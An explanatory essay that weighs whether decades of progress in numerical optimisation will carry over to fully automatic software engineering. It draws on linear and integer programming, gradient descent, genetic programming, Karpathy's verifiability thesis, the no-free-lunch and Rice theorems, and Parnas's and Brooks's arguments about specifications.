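# Progress in numerical optimisation and whether it will extend to fully automatic software engineering

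## What numerical optimisation is, and what it would mean to automate software engineering fully

Numerical optimisation uses computation to find the values of variables that make a stated quantity as large or as small as possible, within stated limits. Airlines use it to draw up schedules, power companies to decide which plants to run, and investors to divide money among assets. Neural networks, the models behind current AI systems, are also trained this way. Researchers have made optimisation methods faster by very large factors since the 1980s, and some people expect such progress to lead eventually to machines that engineer software with no human help. Sceptics answer that the gains came on problems someone had already stated mathematically, and that much of the work in software is getting a problem to that stage. Judging between these views requires knowing fairly precisely what an optimisation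 method needs before it can start and what "automating software engineering" would include.

### Variables, objective and constraints

*Convex Optimization*, the slides that accompany Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook, describes every optimisation problem in terms of variables, an objective and constraints. The variables are the numbers to choose. The objective is a quantity, calculated from those numbers, that should be as small (or as large) as possible. The constraints are conditions that the choice must meet. A solution is a choice with the best objective value among those that meet all the constraints. In one of the slides' examples, an investor builds a portfolio. The variables are the amounts to put into each asset, and the constraints include the total budget and a minimum return.

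A problem with two variables is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a bakery makes x batches of buns and y batches of cakes a day. Buns bring in 3 units of profit a batch and cakes bring in 2. The oven has room for four batches. A batch of buns takes one kilo of butter, a batch of cakes takes three, and the bakery has nine kilos. The shop can sell at most three batches of buns. In symbols:

maximise 3x + 2y
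subject to x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 9, x ≤ 3, and x, y ≥ 0.

On a graph, each constraint cuts off everything on one side of a straight line, and what remains is a region with five corners. Because the objective is also linear, it always reaches its highest value at a corner, so it is enough to compare these:

| Buns (x) | Cakes (y) | Profit (3x + 2y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
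| 1.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 |

The best plan is three batches of buns and one of cakes, for a profit of 11. No plan can do better, because the profit 3x + 2y equals 2(x + y) + x. Since x + y is at most 4 and x is at most 3, the profit is at most 8 + 3 = 11. Anyone can check this proof without knowing how the plan was found.

### Linear programs, integer programs and gradient descent

The bakery's problem is a linear program (LP) because its objective and constraints are all linear in the variables. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) gives the general form as minimise cᵀx subject to Ax = b and l ≤ x ≤ u, where x is the list of variables, c holds their costs, A and b describe the limits on resources, and l and u are lower and upper bounds. Large problems have too many corners to list. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947,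 moves from one corner to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better, and in a linear program that last corner is the best one overall. In the bakery it could go from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 1) and stop. The first LP solved with it had 9 constraints and 77 variables and took 120 person-days of hand calculation. According to Bixby, modern LP programs, called solvers, regularly handle millions of constraints and variables.

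A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the bakery can bake only whole batches, and the shop can now sell up to 3.5 batches of buns. If a solver ignores the whole-number rule, the best plan is x = 3.5 and y = 0.5, for a profit of 11.5. That plan is unusable, but it shows that no whole-number plan can earn more than 11.5. The solver then splits the problem into two versions, one with x ≤ 3 and one with x ≥ 4. The version with x ≥ 4 breaks the sales limit, so the solver drops it. The version with x ≤ 3 gives (3, 1) and a profit of 11. Both values are whole numbers and no other versions remain, so the search ends. This method is called branch and bound, and Land and Doig published it in 1960. On harder problems, repeated splitting produces a huge tree, and the solver tracks the best whole-number solution found so far and the best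 value still possible in the unexplored branches. When the gap between the two reaches zero, the solution is provably optimal. Bixby notes that in practice people are often satisfied with a good solution and a small gap.

How someone writes a problem down can greatly affect how hard it is to solve. Bixby describes a customer's model with only 44 constraints and 51 variables on which branch and bound made no progress in 1.4 days and 32 million branches. The model set no limits on its whole-number variables, and the search kept moving to more extreme values. He gives a small example of the same difficulty: maximise x + y, where x and y are whole numbers and 2x + 2y ≤ 1. A person quickly sees that the answer is 0. Branch and bound alone never finishes, because after every split another fractional point remains further out. A preliminary step that detects that x + y must be a whole number solves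 the problem at once.

Gradient descent suits problems where the objective is a complicated curved function that may depend on billions of variables. It starts from a guess, calculates the direction in which the objective falls fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats. For example, to minimise (w − 3)², it might start at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The slope there is −6, so w moves to 0.6. The slope at 0.6 is −4.8, so w moves to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to the minimum at 3. In a neural network, the variables are the weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output, and the objective is usually a measure of its error on a set of examples. Gradient descent needs an objective with a usable slope. It can also settle at a point that no small step improves, even though better points exist elsewhere, and it provides no proof of optimality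 like the one for the bakery.

### The clinic's booking system

Suppose a medical clinic wants a booking system. One part of the job, assigning patients to appointment slots, is already an optimisation problem. For each patient and each slot, a variable is 1 if the patient gets that slot and 0 if not. The constraints are that every patient gets one slot and no slot goes to two patients, and the objective is to minimise the total number of days patients wait. This is a mixed-integer program, and a solver will return a schedule.

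But the clinic asked for software, and the software has to produce more than a schedule. If we optimise the software itself, the variables are the symbols in its code, over perhaps tens of thousands of lines. Some constraints are easy to write, such as no double bookings, a reply within one second, and medical notes visible only to staff who need them. Others are harder, like a requirement that a receptionist can correct a mistake while the patient is standing at the desk. The objective is even harder to write, because the clinic presumably wants short waits, few missed appointments and little time on the telephone, but has never had to say how much of one it would trade for another. A program might reduce missed appointments by refusing anyone who had missed one before. The clinic's staff would reject that program, but they may not have thought to rule out such refusals beforehand.

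Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, did the same exercise with a cash machine. One sentence describes a withdrawal: the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and an amount, and receives the money. They point out that this sentence omits the layout of the screens, the protection of stored passwords against fraud inside the bank, the response time, and the right reaction to every possible error in the machine, the central computer and the lines between them. The bank also wants code that is efficient and easy to modify, at a reasonable cost and by a reasonable date, and these goals conflict. Rich and Waters conclude that requirements are "at best only approximations", which work between people because the programmer makes a good-faith effort to fill the gaps sensibly.

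They thought conversation with a machine in ordinary English was far beyond the reach of AI, and saw no hint of a system with expert knowledge of every field in which people want software. Language models have weakened both points considerably. Their point about incomplete requirements still holds, because the incompleteness comes from the person asking, not the machine. A better machine might fill the gaps as well as a good programmer would, but something has to fill them before there is a complete objective to optimise.

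### Coding and software engineering

Coding means turning a clear request into a program. Software engineering also includes finding out what people need, designing the system, testing it, moving it to new platforms and maintaining it for years. In MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama complains that popular accounts reduce all this to "the undergrad programming part", in which a student is given a specification for a small function and implements it. A specification is a statement of what a program must do that is precise enough to judge the program by. Rich and Waters illustrate how much work comes before it with a company that needs a new accounting system. A manager writes a short, vague request, an accounting expert turns it into detailed requirements, and a systems analyst turns those into a specification before a programmer writes any code.

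There is as much to do after the code is written. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025; senior author Solar-Lezama) lists the tasks beyond writing new code. One is refactoring, which means rewriting working code so that people can read, extend or maintain it more easily. Engineers have rules of thumb for this, such as merging duplicated code when the third copy appears, but the qualities they want are hard to measure and differ between codebases. Another is migration, which means moving code to a different language or version. The paper cites a move between two versions of the programming language Scala that took a year. It also notes that more than 220 billion lines of COBOL, a language from around 1960, are still in use, partly because many companies find replacing them too large an undertaking.

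Gu and colleagues grade tasks by how much of the codebase they touch, how much reasoning they demand and how much a human takes part. These grades help to explain why a program can excel at competition puzzles and still be poor at software engineering. A puzzle may need very clever reasoning inside a single function, whereas a refactoring may need little cleverness but careful changes in hundreds of files.

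### What "fully automatic" means

People have announced automatic programming several times, meaning something different each time. In the 1940s it meant a tool, now called an assembler, that punched the right holes in a paper tape when the programmer supplied short codes for the instructions. In the 1950s it also covered compilers, which translate languages such as Fortran into machine code. Balzer (1973), in *A Global View of Automatic Programming*, defined it as using a computer system to help carry out a task that the user specifies, and admitted that his definition would include compilers and text editors.

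A more ambitious version was in circulation by 1988. *Automated Software Engineering*, a set of course notes from Aalto University, dates Rich and Waters's "cocktail party" description to that year. In this version, the user writes a brief requirement in any field, and the machine returns an efficient program without human help. Rich and Waters thought this unachievable, and observed that every actual project gave up direct use by non-programmers, generality or full automation. In early 2026 Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), the creator of the Redis database, took up the old phrase for software that a programmer produces by closely guiding an AI model. He contrasts it with "vibe coding", in which users describe what they want in general terms and accept the result. "Programming is now automatic, vision is not (yet)," he writes. So the claim that programming has become automatic can be true,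 as people use the term at the time, while engineers remain as necessary as before.

A strict definition avoids this. Software engineering is fully automatic when machines do all the work from a stated need to maintained software, and no engineer supplies or checks any step. The clinic would still say what it wants and complain when it does not get it, but no one with engineering skills would be involved. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, set a similar standard, in which technology companies would no longer need anyone with software engineering expertise. The three founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI models. They are optimistic about automation, but they insist that AI that merely writes code is far from this goal. They point out that compilers already generate nearly all machine code, and the profession has grown.

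Companies' published figures concern the weaker sense. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, and The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* adds that human developers then review it. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* collects similar claims from a dozen firms and warns that they are not always comparable, since some firms count new code and others count shipped code or any work in which AI assisted. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Even Gu and colleagues' highest level of autonomy, at which the AI drives the work and writes both code and tests, allows for a final human check. All of these fall short of the strict definition, even if AI writes nearly all the code.

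### Three routes from optimisation to software

Optimisation could produce software by directly searching program space, the set of all programs that one could write in a given language. The search proposes candidates, and a verifier, an automatic check such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts or rejects them. For example, the specification for a function that returns the larger of two numbers x and y is that the result must be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The program "if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x" passes. Program space grows very fast with length, and with 50 symbols there are already about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols. Changing a single symbol can turn a working program into a useless one, so the search has no smooth slope to follow. For the booking system, this approach would also require a complete specification at the start.

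A second possibility is to train a network that is itself the program. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, and the trained network is the product. Engineers build systems this way to recognise speech or images, tasks for which nobody managed to write adequate rules by hand. The clinic could use such a network to predict which patients will miss their appointments. It would be unwise to keep the appointment book in one, because the book has to be exact and nobody can change one rule in a network's weights the way a programmer changes a line of code.

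Developers can also train a network that writes programs. Gradient descent fits a language model to a large body of existing text and code, and further training often rewards the model for code that passes tests. The trained model writes ordinary code, which people can read, run and edit. Today's coding agents, language models that read, write and run code over many steps to complete a task, are built this way. The training objective is based on other people's text and other tasks, and the clinic requests its booking system in plain English only after training. Better optimisation therefore helps the clinic to the extent that what the model learned on those tasks carries over to this one, including how to guess what the clinic forgot to mention.

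## The optimistic case: writing software is an optimisation problem

No single author has set out the whole optimistic case. Researchers, programmers and company founders have each defended parts of it, and together the parts make an argument with four premises:

1. Optimisation methods have improved steadily for decades and will go on improving.
2. These improvements carry over to the training of neural networks.
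3. Finding a program is a search, and optimisation methods can guide it.
4. Automatic checks can tell whether software is good, so its quality can serve as an objective.

Therefore, machines will eventually do all of software engineering.

This conclusion is strong because "all" covers the clinic's vague request and the years of maintenance as well as the code.

### Optimisation keeps improving, and neural networks benefit

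The case for continued progress rests mostly on how much solvers have improved since the 1980s. Optimists can also point out that, for most practical problems, nobody has proved that today's methods are close to the best possible. Better methods are also worth a lot of money to airlines, power companies and AI developers, so people will keep looking for them. We can't predict from this how fast progress will be, but a complete halt would be surprising.

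Simon Willison's *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”* quotes a comparison of neural network training costs by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee. In 2019 OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on 32 specialised chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. By January 2026 Karpathy could train a model with a slightly higher score on the same set of 22 evaluations in about three hours, for $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

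That figure reflects newer chips, cheaper rental, better training text and better methods, so it overstates the contribution of optimisation methods. But the optimist's argument works as long as a given result gets cheaper every year, whatever the cause.

### Programs as something to search for

The idea of searching for programs is almost as old as the computer. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1948 proposed an "evolutionary search" among combinations of genes, judged by survival value. John Koza worked for more than two decades on genetic programming, which breeds a population of programs and favours those that score best. In a 1992 book he claimed that virtually every problem in artificial intelligence amounts to a search for a computer program. If so, a programmer who can score attempts at a problem does not need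 to know how to solve it.

Karpathy said much the same of neural networks in a 2017 essay called "Software 2.0". In a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduces, he restates the idea that developers specify an objective, such as accuracy at classifying images, and gradient descent searches program space for a network that does well on it. In *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, he calls the result "code written by an optimization". He adds that developers then spend much of their time curating data instead of designing algorithms, so the process he describes still needs people.

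Some developers extend the comparison to coding agents. Paulson, in *stochastic agentic ascent*, treats the code as the weights, the agent as the optimiser, and each prompt as a signal for which way to step. He takes the objective to be the developer's "vibes", meaning a general sense of whether the result is right. Many people do work with agents this way, but this is weak evidence for full automation because a person still has to judge the result after each step.

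All of this depends on guiding the search well. With 50 possible symbols, each extra symbol multiplies the number of candidate programs by 50, so a computer 13,900 times faster would let a blind search cover programs only two symbols longer. Koza's research group had a speed-up of this size between its first computer and its last, and gained far more from it than a blind search would have, because genetic programming concentrates on candidates that already partly work.

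### Koza's claim about computing power

Koza's evidence comes from his group's results on five successive computer systems. He calls a result "human-competitive" if it meets at least one of eight criteria, such as matching a patented invention or beating the best human solution to a long-standing problem.

| Computer system | Period | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
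| Single Lisp machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64-node transputer machine | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec machine | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70-node Alpha machine | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000-node Pentium II machine | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The results also became more impressive. The first machine solved only toy problems. Later ones reproduced the functions of twentieth-century patents, then of patents issued after 2000. The group then ran the largest machine for about 29 days at a time, over nine times longer than usual, and obtained two inventions that earned a new patent. Counting those long runs, Koza puts the total increase in computing power at about 130,000-fold. He predicted that more computing power would produce more results and more complex ones. He calculated that if capacity kept doubling every 18 months, a computation that took 80 hours would take about 48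 minutes a decade later.

Koza says only that results and computing power are "broadly correlated". The number of results per machine goes up, down and up again. One group did all the work, and its members gained experience and chose harder problems as their computers improved, so the table does not show how much each change contributed. Most of the products were circuits, controllers and other designs that a simulator could score, and none was a large software system. The record does support the more modest claim that a guided search can turn extra computing power into better designs when it has a good way to score them.

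Later work found another source of guidance in human examples. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy described working on OpenAI's Universe project, which tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks it came far too early. An agent that presses keys more or less at random hardly ever earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, which has already learned a great deal from human text. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts rather than once in a trillion, training has successes to reinforce.

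### Karpathy's verifiability thesis

Karpathy's November 2025 post also gives a rule for predicting which tasks AI will master. If a task is verifiable, he argues, developers can optimise for it directly or by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The test is "to what extent an AI can 'practice' something". Practice requires an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can begin; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt. MarketNews's repost of the text also includes his claim that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to automate.

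Parts of the clinic's booking system meet all three conditions. A developer can restore a test copy of the appointment database in seconds, so every attempt starts from the same state. A simulation can run through a year of bookings in minutes. A short script can count the double bookings. But testing whether a receptionist can correct a mistake at the desk takes a real receptionist and perhaps several weeks of use. The clinic cannot repeat those weeks many times from the same starting point, and the result is the receptionist's opinion rather than a score.

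According to a summary of one of Karpathy's talks, traditional software automates what people can specify, while language models and reinforcement learning automate what people can verify. Verifying is often much easier than specifying. For example, a developer may not know which lines to change to make a program run faster, but can easily time it.

In March 2026 Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, tried this on Liquid, a 20-year-old program that fills in templates for web pages. Willison describes how Lütke had a coding agent run about 120 experiments, using a script that ran the test suite and reported the program's speed. The variables were the lines of code, the objective was speed, and the constraints were 974 unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual parts of a program. The resulting version handled templates 53 percent faster on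 the benchmark and made 61 percent fewer memory allocations, which is impressive because hundreds of people had already worked on Liquid. Willison thinks this would have been impossible without the tests. They already recorded what Liquid should do, so the agent did not have to work that out.

Verifiability may not be the only reason that AI has improved so quickly at coding. In April 2026 Karpathy also gave a commercial reason, which is that businesses value coding highly, so AI companies focus the largest share of their staff on it. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach reports a talk in which Karpathy made the related point that a model's abilities depend on what its developers choose to include in training. Karpathy's example was the jump in chess ability from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Optimists may find this encouraging, since AI companies could focus on the rest of software engineering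 next. But it makes the rapid progress in coding harder to interpret, because we do not know how much came from verifiability and how much from effort.

### Mechanize's plan for the rest of the job

Most of what engineers do has no ready-made test suite. Erdil and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, have a plan for this. They begin with AI's "bitter lesson", that methods designed by hand tend to lose to methods that apply large amounts of computing power to search and learning. They accept that today's learning algorithms are far less efficient than the human brain, but they think the main obstacle to automating software engineering is a lack of data. They compare the situation to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980, which would have been too little to learn from even with enough computing power.

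Erdil and colleagues would first train a model on records of professionals doing the job, so that it succeeds often enough to earn some rewards. The model would then practise by reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real work. In May 2025 they considered the existing environments very crude, and compared training in them to learning software engineering without internet access or standard tools, and without ever working with more than two people at once. Models trained this way were good at the narrow tasks they had practised but did not generalise well beyond them. Erdil and colleagues expect richer and more varied environments to fix this, much as larger collections of text made language models more general. They believe models could eventually learn from their successes and failures in real jobs, without needing a custom grader for every task.

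Mechanize builds training environments, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that environments are what the field lacks. Its founders nevertheless acknowledge that some work is hard to grade. They say it is easy to check whether new code passes a thorough set of existing tests, but far harder to judge whether a model has served a customer who has no full specification in mind, whether its code will be maintainable, or whether it has avoided early decisions that will cause trouble later.

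Their answer to this difficulty relies on generalisation, which they support mainly by comparison with language models. The comparison may not hold, because internet text contained examples of an enormous range of human activity, including activities that nobody knew how to grade, while training environments contain only tasks that someone has managed to build and score. A model might become very good at all of these tasks and still be poor at noticing what the clinic forgot to ask for. But practice on many varied projects might teach it to notice such omissions, and nobody can settle the matter by argument alone.

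### Why the case is hard to dismiss

One strength of the optimistic case is that it needs no theory of intelligence. Koza compared twelve designs found by his group's search with the patented circuits and lens systems whose functions they reproduced. Only two infringed the original patents. The other ten either avoided the wording of the patent or were quite different designs. The search had no information about how the inventors had reasoned. Someone who objects that machines do not really understand software would therefore also have to explain why a search without understanding could not find good programs.

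Paulson adds that users and chief executives have always treated software as a black box, caring about what it does and not how it works. This might let optimists answer worries about unreadable code. Engineers value readable code because other engineers will have to change it. If machines did all the maintenance, code would have to be easy for machines to change, and a developer could measure that by giving them changes to make. This answer is weaker if people ever have to take over the maintenance again, or investigate why the software refused a patient an appointment.

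Confident claims about limits have also held up poorly, including Rich and Waters's doubts about conversation in ordinary English. In a more recent example, Karpathy found coding agents unhelpful in autumn 2025 for nanochat, his small open-source project for training a chatbot. The agents kept misreading its unusual code because they assumed it followed the usual conventions. By February 2026 he was writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". A few weeks later he had a system in which an agent ran hundreds of experiments to improve nanochat's training.

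This shows how quickly a judgement based on current models can go out of date. It does not completely reverse his earlier verdict, because writing unusual code exactly as its owner wants it is a different job from improving a training run that has a measured result. Earlier mistakes about limits cannot prove that there are none, but the failures of this year's agents are not enough to justify pessimism.

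### Eventually and soon

Someone can accept the whole argument and still expect full automation to take a long time. In the October 2025 interview with Patel, a month before his post on verifiability, Karpathy said it would take about a decade to build agents that could work like an employee or an intern. He thought agents at the time lacked intelligence, could not use computers well enough, and did not remember what people told them. He called the problems tractable but difficult, and admitted that the ten-year figure was an intuition, formed over about 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

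The two positions are compatible because verifiability mainly affects the order in which AI will take over tasks. According to Dubach, Karpathy thinks that everything can be automated eventually. Erdil and colleagues similarly suggest that software engineering could be among the first white-collar jobs to start being automated and among the last to be fully automated. AI would soon write most of the code, but people might keep the remaining duties until AI had taken over much of the other work done at computers.

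Karpathy's enthusiasm has grown since then. In June 2026, commenting on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, he wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". Many of his examples were dashboards, visualisers and small apps for a single use. Someone who asks for one can usually see at once whether it does the job, and can throw it away afterwards. The clinic will depend on its booking system for years, so early success would be much weaker evidence that the system meets its needs.

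Continued improvement does not guarantee that full automation will eventually arrive. Suppose each year's gain is half the previous year's. Progress never stops, but the total never reaches twice the first year's gain. If full automation requires three times the first year's gain, it never arrives. The optimist therefore has to show both that progress will continue and that it will go far enough.

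### The premise that bears the most weight

The conclusion depends most on the claim that automatic checks can tell whether software is good. If optimisation methods improved more slowly, full automation would probably just come later, and more computing power might make up some of the difference. If one way of searching for programs failed, another might succeed. But if the checks leave out something important, better optimisation cannot correct the omission. It may even make the results worse, because a strong optimiser would probably find solutions that a weak one might never reach, such as refusing patients who have missed an appointment.

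Koza mentions the same gap when he explains why his group's designs differed so much from the patented ones. The score that guided the search did not in general include every consideration that may have passed through the original inventor's mind. This was an advantage for a lens or an electronic filter, because engineers could state most of what they needed and leave the search free to settle the rest in unexpected ways. The same freedom would be less welcome in the clinic's software, where it could lead to unexpected changes in how patients are treated.

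Sometimes only one person can carry out a check. An article from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes how the programmer Tim Bray read an AI-generated biography of himself and found some big errors, along with many subtle ones that nobody else would have noticed. Much of the knowledge behind the clinic's request is similarly limited to the people who work there, because they have never written it down.

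Optimists can reply that developers will keep turning such knowledge into checks, perhaps with AI models writing many of them. They can also point out that human engineers manage without a complete automatic check. Engineers ask questions, make sensible guesses and fix what turns out to be wrong, and a machine might learn to do the same. This second reply is a good one, but it makes the argument depend on how well skills learned in training carry over to unscored work, instead of on automatic checks.

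## The pessimistic case: progress on equations does not carry over to software

Most pessimists accept that optimisation methods have improved, but doubt that the improvement will help with software as much as it helped with schedules and portfolios. This doubt has two versions. The strong version holds that optimisation will never find large programs, because program space is too big and too irregular to search. The narrow version holds that optimisation will eventually find any program that an automatic check can recognise, but that people will still have to decide what to build and judge the result. A machine that wrote a large, working program from a complete specification would refute the strong version but not the narrow one.

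Support for the strong version comes mainly from two theorems. The narrow version rests on the experience of people who built large systems.

### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well when we average over every possible problem. In their setting there is a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible scores. A problem is a function f that gives each candidate a score, so there are |Y|^|X| possible problems. A search method tries a candidate, sees its score, and uses everything it has seen so far to choose another candidate that it has not yet tried. Write d for the list of scores it has seen after m tries. Then for any two methods a₁ and a₂, and any list d,

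Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all possible problems f. If every problem is equally likely, neither method has a better chance than the other of turning up a good list of scores.

To see why, suppose there are three candidate programs, A, B and C, and each either works or fails, which gives eight possible problems. One method tries A and then B. A more elaborate one tries C first, then A if C failed or B if C worked. Each method finds a working program within two tries on six of the eight problems. The elaborate method gains nothing from reacting to C, because C's result carries no information about A or B. In the four problems where C fails, A works in two and fails in two.

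Hill climbing keeps moving to a better neighbouring candidate. The theorem implies that, averaged over all problems, it is no better at finding a maximum than a method that keeps moving to a worse one. It also implies that any method that beats random search on some problems must lose to it on the rest.

A pessimist might conclude that we can learn little about searching for software from decades of progress on linear programs. This is largely right. The simplex algorithm depends on the corners of a linear program, and program space has no such corners, so a faster simplex algorithm does not help us explore it.

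The other conclusion, that no general method can be good at finding programs, does not follow. Almost all of the problems in the average assign scores to candidates effectively at random. In software, the score of one program carries information about others. If a booking program passes 90 of 100 tests, a version with one function rewritten will often pass most of the same tests. Wolpert and Macready themselves write that the problems people face in practice are certainly not all equally likely. The theorem also covers only methods that learn about a problem by scoring complete candidates. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, the method behind mixed-integer solvers, because it uses the costs of partial solutions. A coding agent also gets more than a score, since it can read an error message and see which line failed.

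The theorem also applies to people. A human programmer who knew only the scores of past attempts at a problem would have the same average performance as a machine, yet human programmers do produce large programs.

Wolpert and Macready caution, however, that a problem's structure helps only if someone knows what it is and the method fits it. In their example, the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, years of research produced methods that suit the routes people care about. Training on a vast amount of human code plausibly provides a similar fit for software, because the model then proposes the sort of program that people tend to write. The fit may be poorer for unusual software, as Karpathy found when agents kept misreading his nanochat code. In *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the theorems, Strauss and Balasubramanian suggest that many papers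 would never appear if their authors had to explain how they had got around the result. Anyone who claims that a search method will work on all software should have to explain this too.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of a program's behaviour, meaning those that depend only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

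The clinic's booking system can illustrate the proof. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever double-book. For any program P, we could write another that runs P and then, if P finishes, gives two patients the same slot. This new program double-books only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

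Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program, so automatic checks can still show that some software is good. A useful checker can return "don't know", and the developer can throw away the programs it cannot decide. A search needs only one program that it can show to be good, so discarding a million other good ones loses only time. Many programming languages already include checks of this kind, which reject some harmless programs to exclude a whole class of errors.

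A programmer can also write code so that it is easy to check. A loop that goes once through today's forty appointments plainly finishes. But nobody knows whether a program would ever stop if it tried the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on until it found one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. The answer depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle since 1742. Human engineers are no better than machines at deciding such cases, but they manage because a booking system hardly ever contains one.

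Neither this theorem nor any other theorem about checkers provides the property to check. A property such as "never double-books" is easy to state, but "is good software for this clinic" is hard to define.

### When success is all or nothing

*Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (I)*, a personal essay by nielok, makes a less formal argument for the strong version. Gradient descent needs small changes to have small effects, and the essay argues that much of the world does not work this way. A proof is either valid or not, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Feedback may also arrive long after the decision that caused it. The essay concludes that networks trained by gradient descent will not be enough to produce superhuman intelligence.

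Developers can partly get round this because the rate at which a model writes passing programs can change smoothly, even if individual programs pass or fail abruptly. If a model succeeds in 10 attempts out of 1,000, a small adjustment to its weights might raise that to 11, and training can favour such adjustments. The difficulty returns when the success rate is practically zero, as it was for the web agents in OpenAI's Universe project. In any case, according to the essay, evolutionary search should succeed where gradient descent fails, with neural networks proposing the candidates. The essay's argument therefore counts against relying on a single optimisation method, but gives no reason to think that all methods will fail.

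### Parnas and the specification

The narrow version of the pessimistic case is older than language models. In 1985, when the United States was planning the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield against nuclear missiles, the computer scientist David Parnas argued that nobody could build trustworthy software for it. He also considered whether automatic programming might help, and Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, quotes his answer that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than people had before.

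The joke reflects a dilemma. If a specification describes the steps of the solution, writing it is already programming. If it describes only the result, Parnas expected the machine to produce a hopelessly inefficient program. For example, someone might specify a sorted list of patients as one in which no name comes alphabetically before the name above it. A machine could satisfy this by trying every arrangement until one fits, but twenty patients have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements.

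Parnas also had practical experience of writing specifications. From 1977 he worked with the US Navy to rebuild an existing real-time program using the best academic methods. The Navy expected this to take two to four years, but the work was still going on in 1985. The team showed that a complete and precise statement of requirements was possible. But the decisions behind it were hard to make, and often stayed hard until people could try a working system. Missile defence had no similar system to learn from, and nobody had enough information to write a specification that others could trust.

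Language models have resolved much of the dilemma. A developer can now describe a result in ordinary English and get reasonably efficient code, because the model has learned standard methods from existing programs. It can sort the patients without being told how and without trying every arrangement. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, also objected at the time that "no law of computer science" prevents the verification of even the most complex programs. This is compatible with Rice's theorem, which does not rule out a proof about any particular well-written program.

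Neither reply deals with missing information. If nobody knows what an attack would look like, a faster search won't supply that information, and a proof can only show that the software meets a specification that may be wrong. The clinic, by contrast, can try a booking system for a month and ask for changes. Parnas's argument is therefore much stronger for software that has to work the first time.

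### Brooks on essence and accident

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which are inherent in the task, and accidental ones, which come from the tools of the day. Working out a design is an essential difficulty that includes deciding what the data are, how they relate and what should happen to them, while expressing the design in a programming language is an accidental one.

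Brooks derived a limit on productivity from this. Suppose accidental work takes up a share s of all effort. A tool that eliminates it leaves 1 − s of the effort, so productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). If s is a half, the factor is 2. For a factor of 10, s must be nine-tenths. Brooks thought that earlier inventions, above all high-level languages, had already removed most of the accidental work, so no single new tool would bring a tenfold gain within a decade. One reader of Steve Newman's essay on AI and large projects, discussed below, similarly reports that AI writes over 90 percent of his code but he is no faster, because writing code was a small part of the job.

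Brooks names complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility as the inherent properties that make software hard. Conformity, perhaps the least obvious, means that the clinic's software has to match the insurer's forms and the hospital's patient numbers. Different people designed these at different times, so neither an engineer nor a machine could deduce them by reasoning. A physicist, by contrast, can hope that simple laws lie behind a complicated phenomenon. Invisibility means that software has no natural picture. A client can see from a floor plan that a door is missing, but there is no comparable drawing of a booking system.

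Brooks also anticipated the comparison between equations and software. In 1986, automatic programming already worked for sorting and for some differential equations, where a system could take a statement of the problem, choose a method and generate the program. He explained that a few parameters describe these problems, that many solution methods are known, and that analysts have worked out explicit rules for choosing among them. He found it "hard even to imagine" how the technique could extend to ordinary software, where such conditions are rare.

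This argument has held up poorly, because language models now generate ordinary software from loose descriptions, without a list of parameters or explicit rules for choosing a method. Harel (1992), in *Biting the silver bullet*, had already replied to both Brooks and Parnas. He agreed with most of their specific points but was more optimistic because of developments too recent for them to have considered. He also criticised Brooks for assessing each invention separately and looking only ten years ahead.

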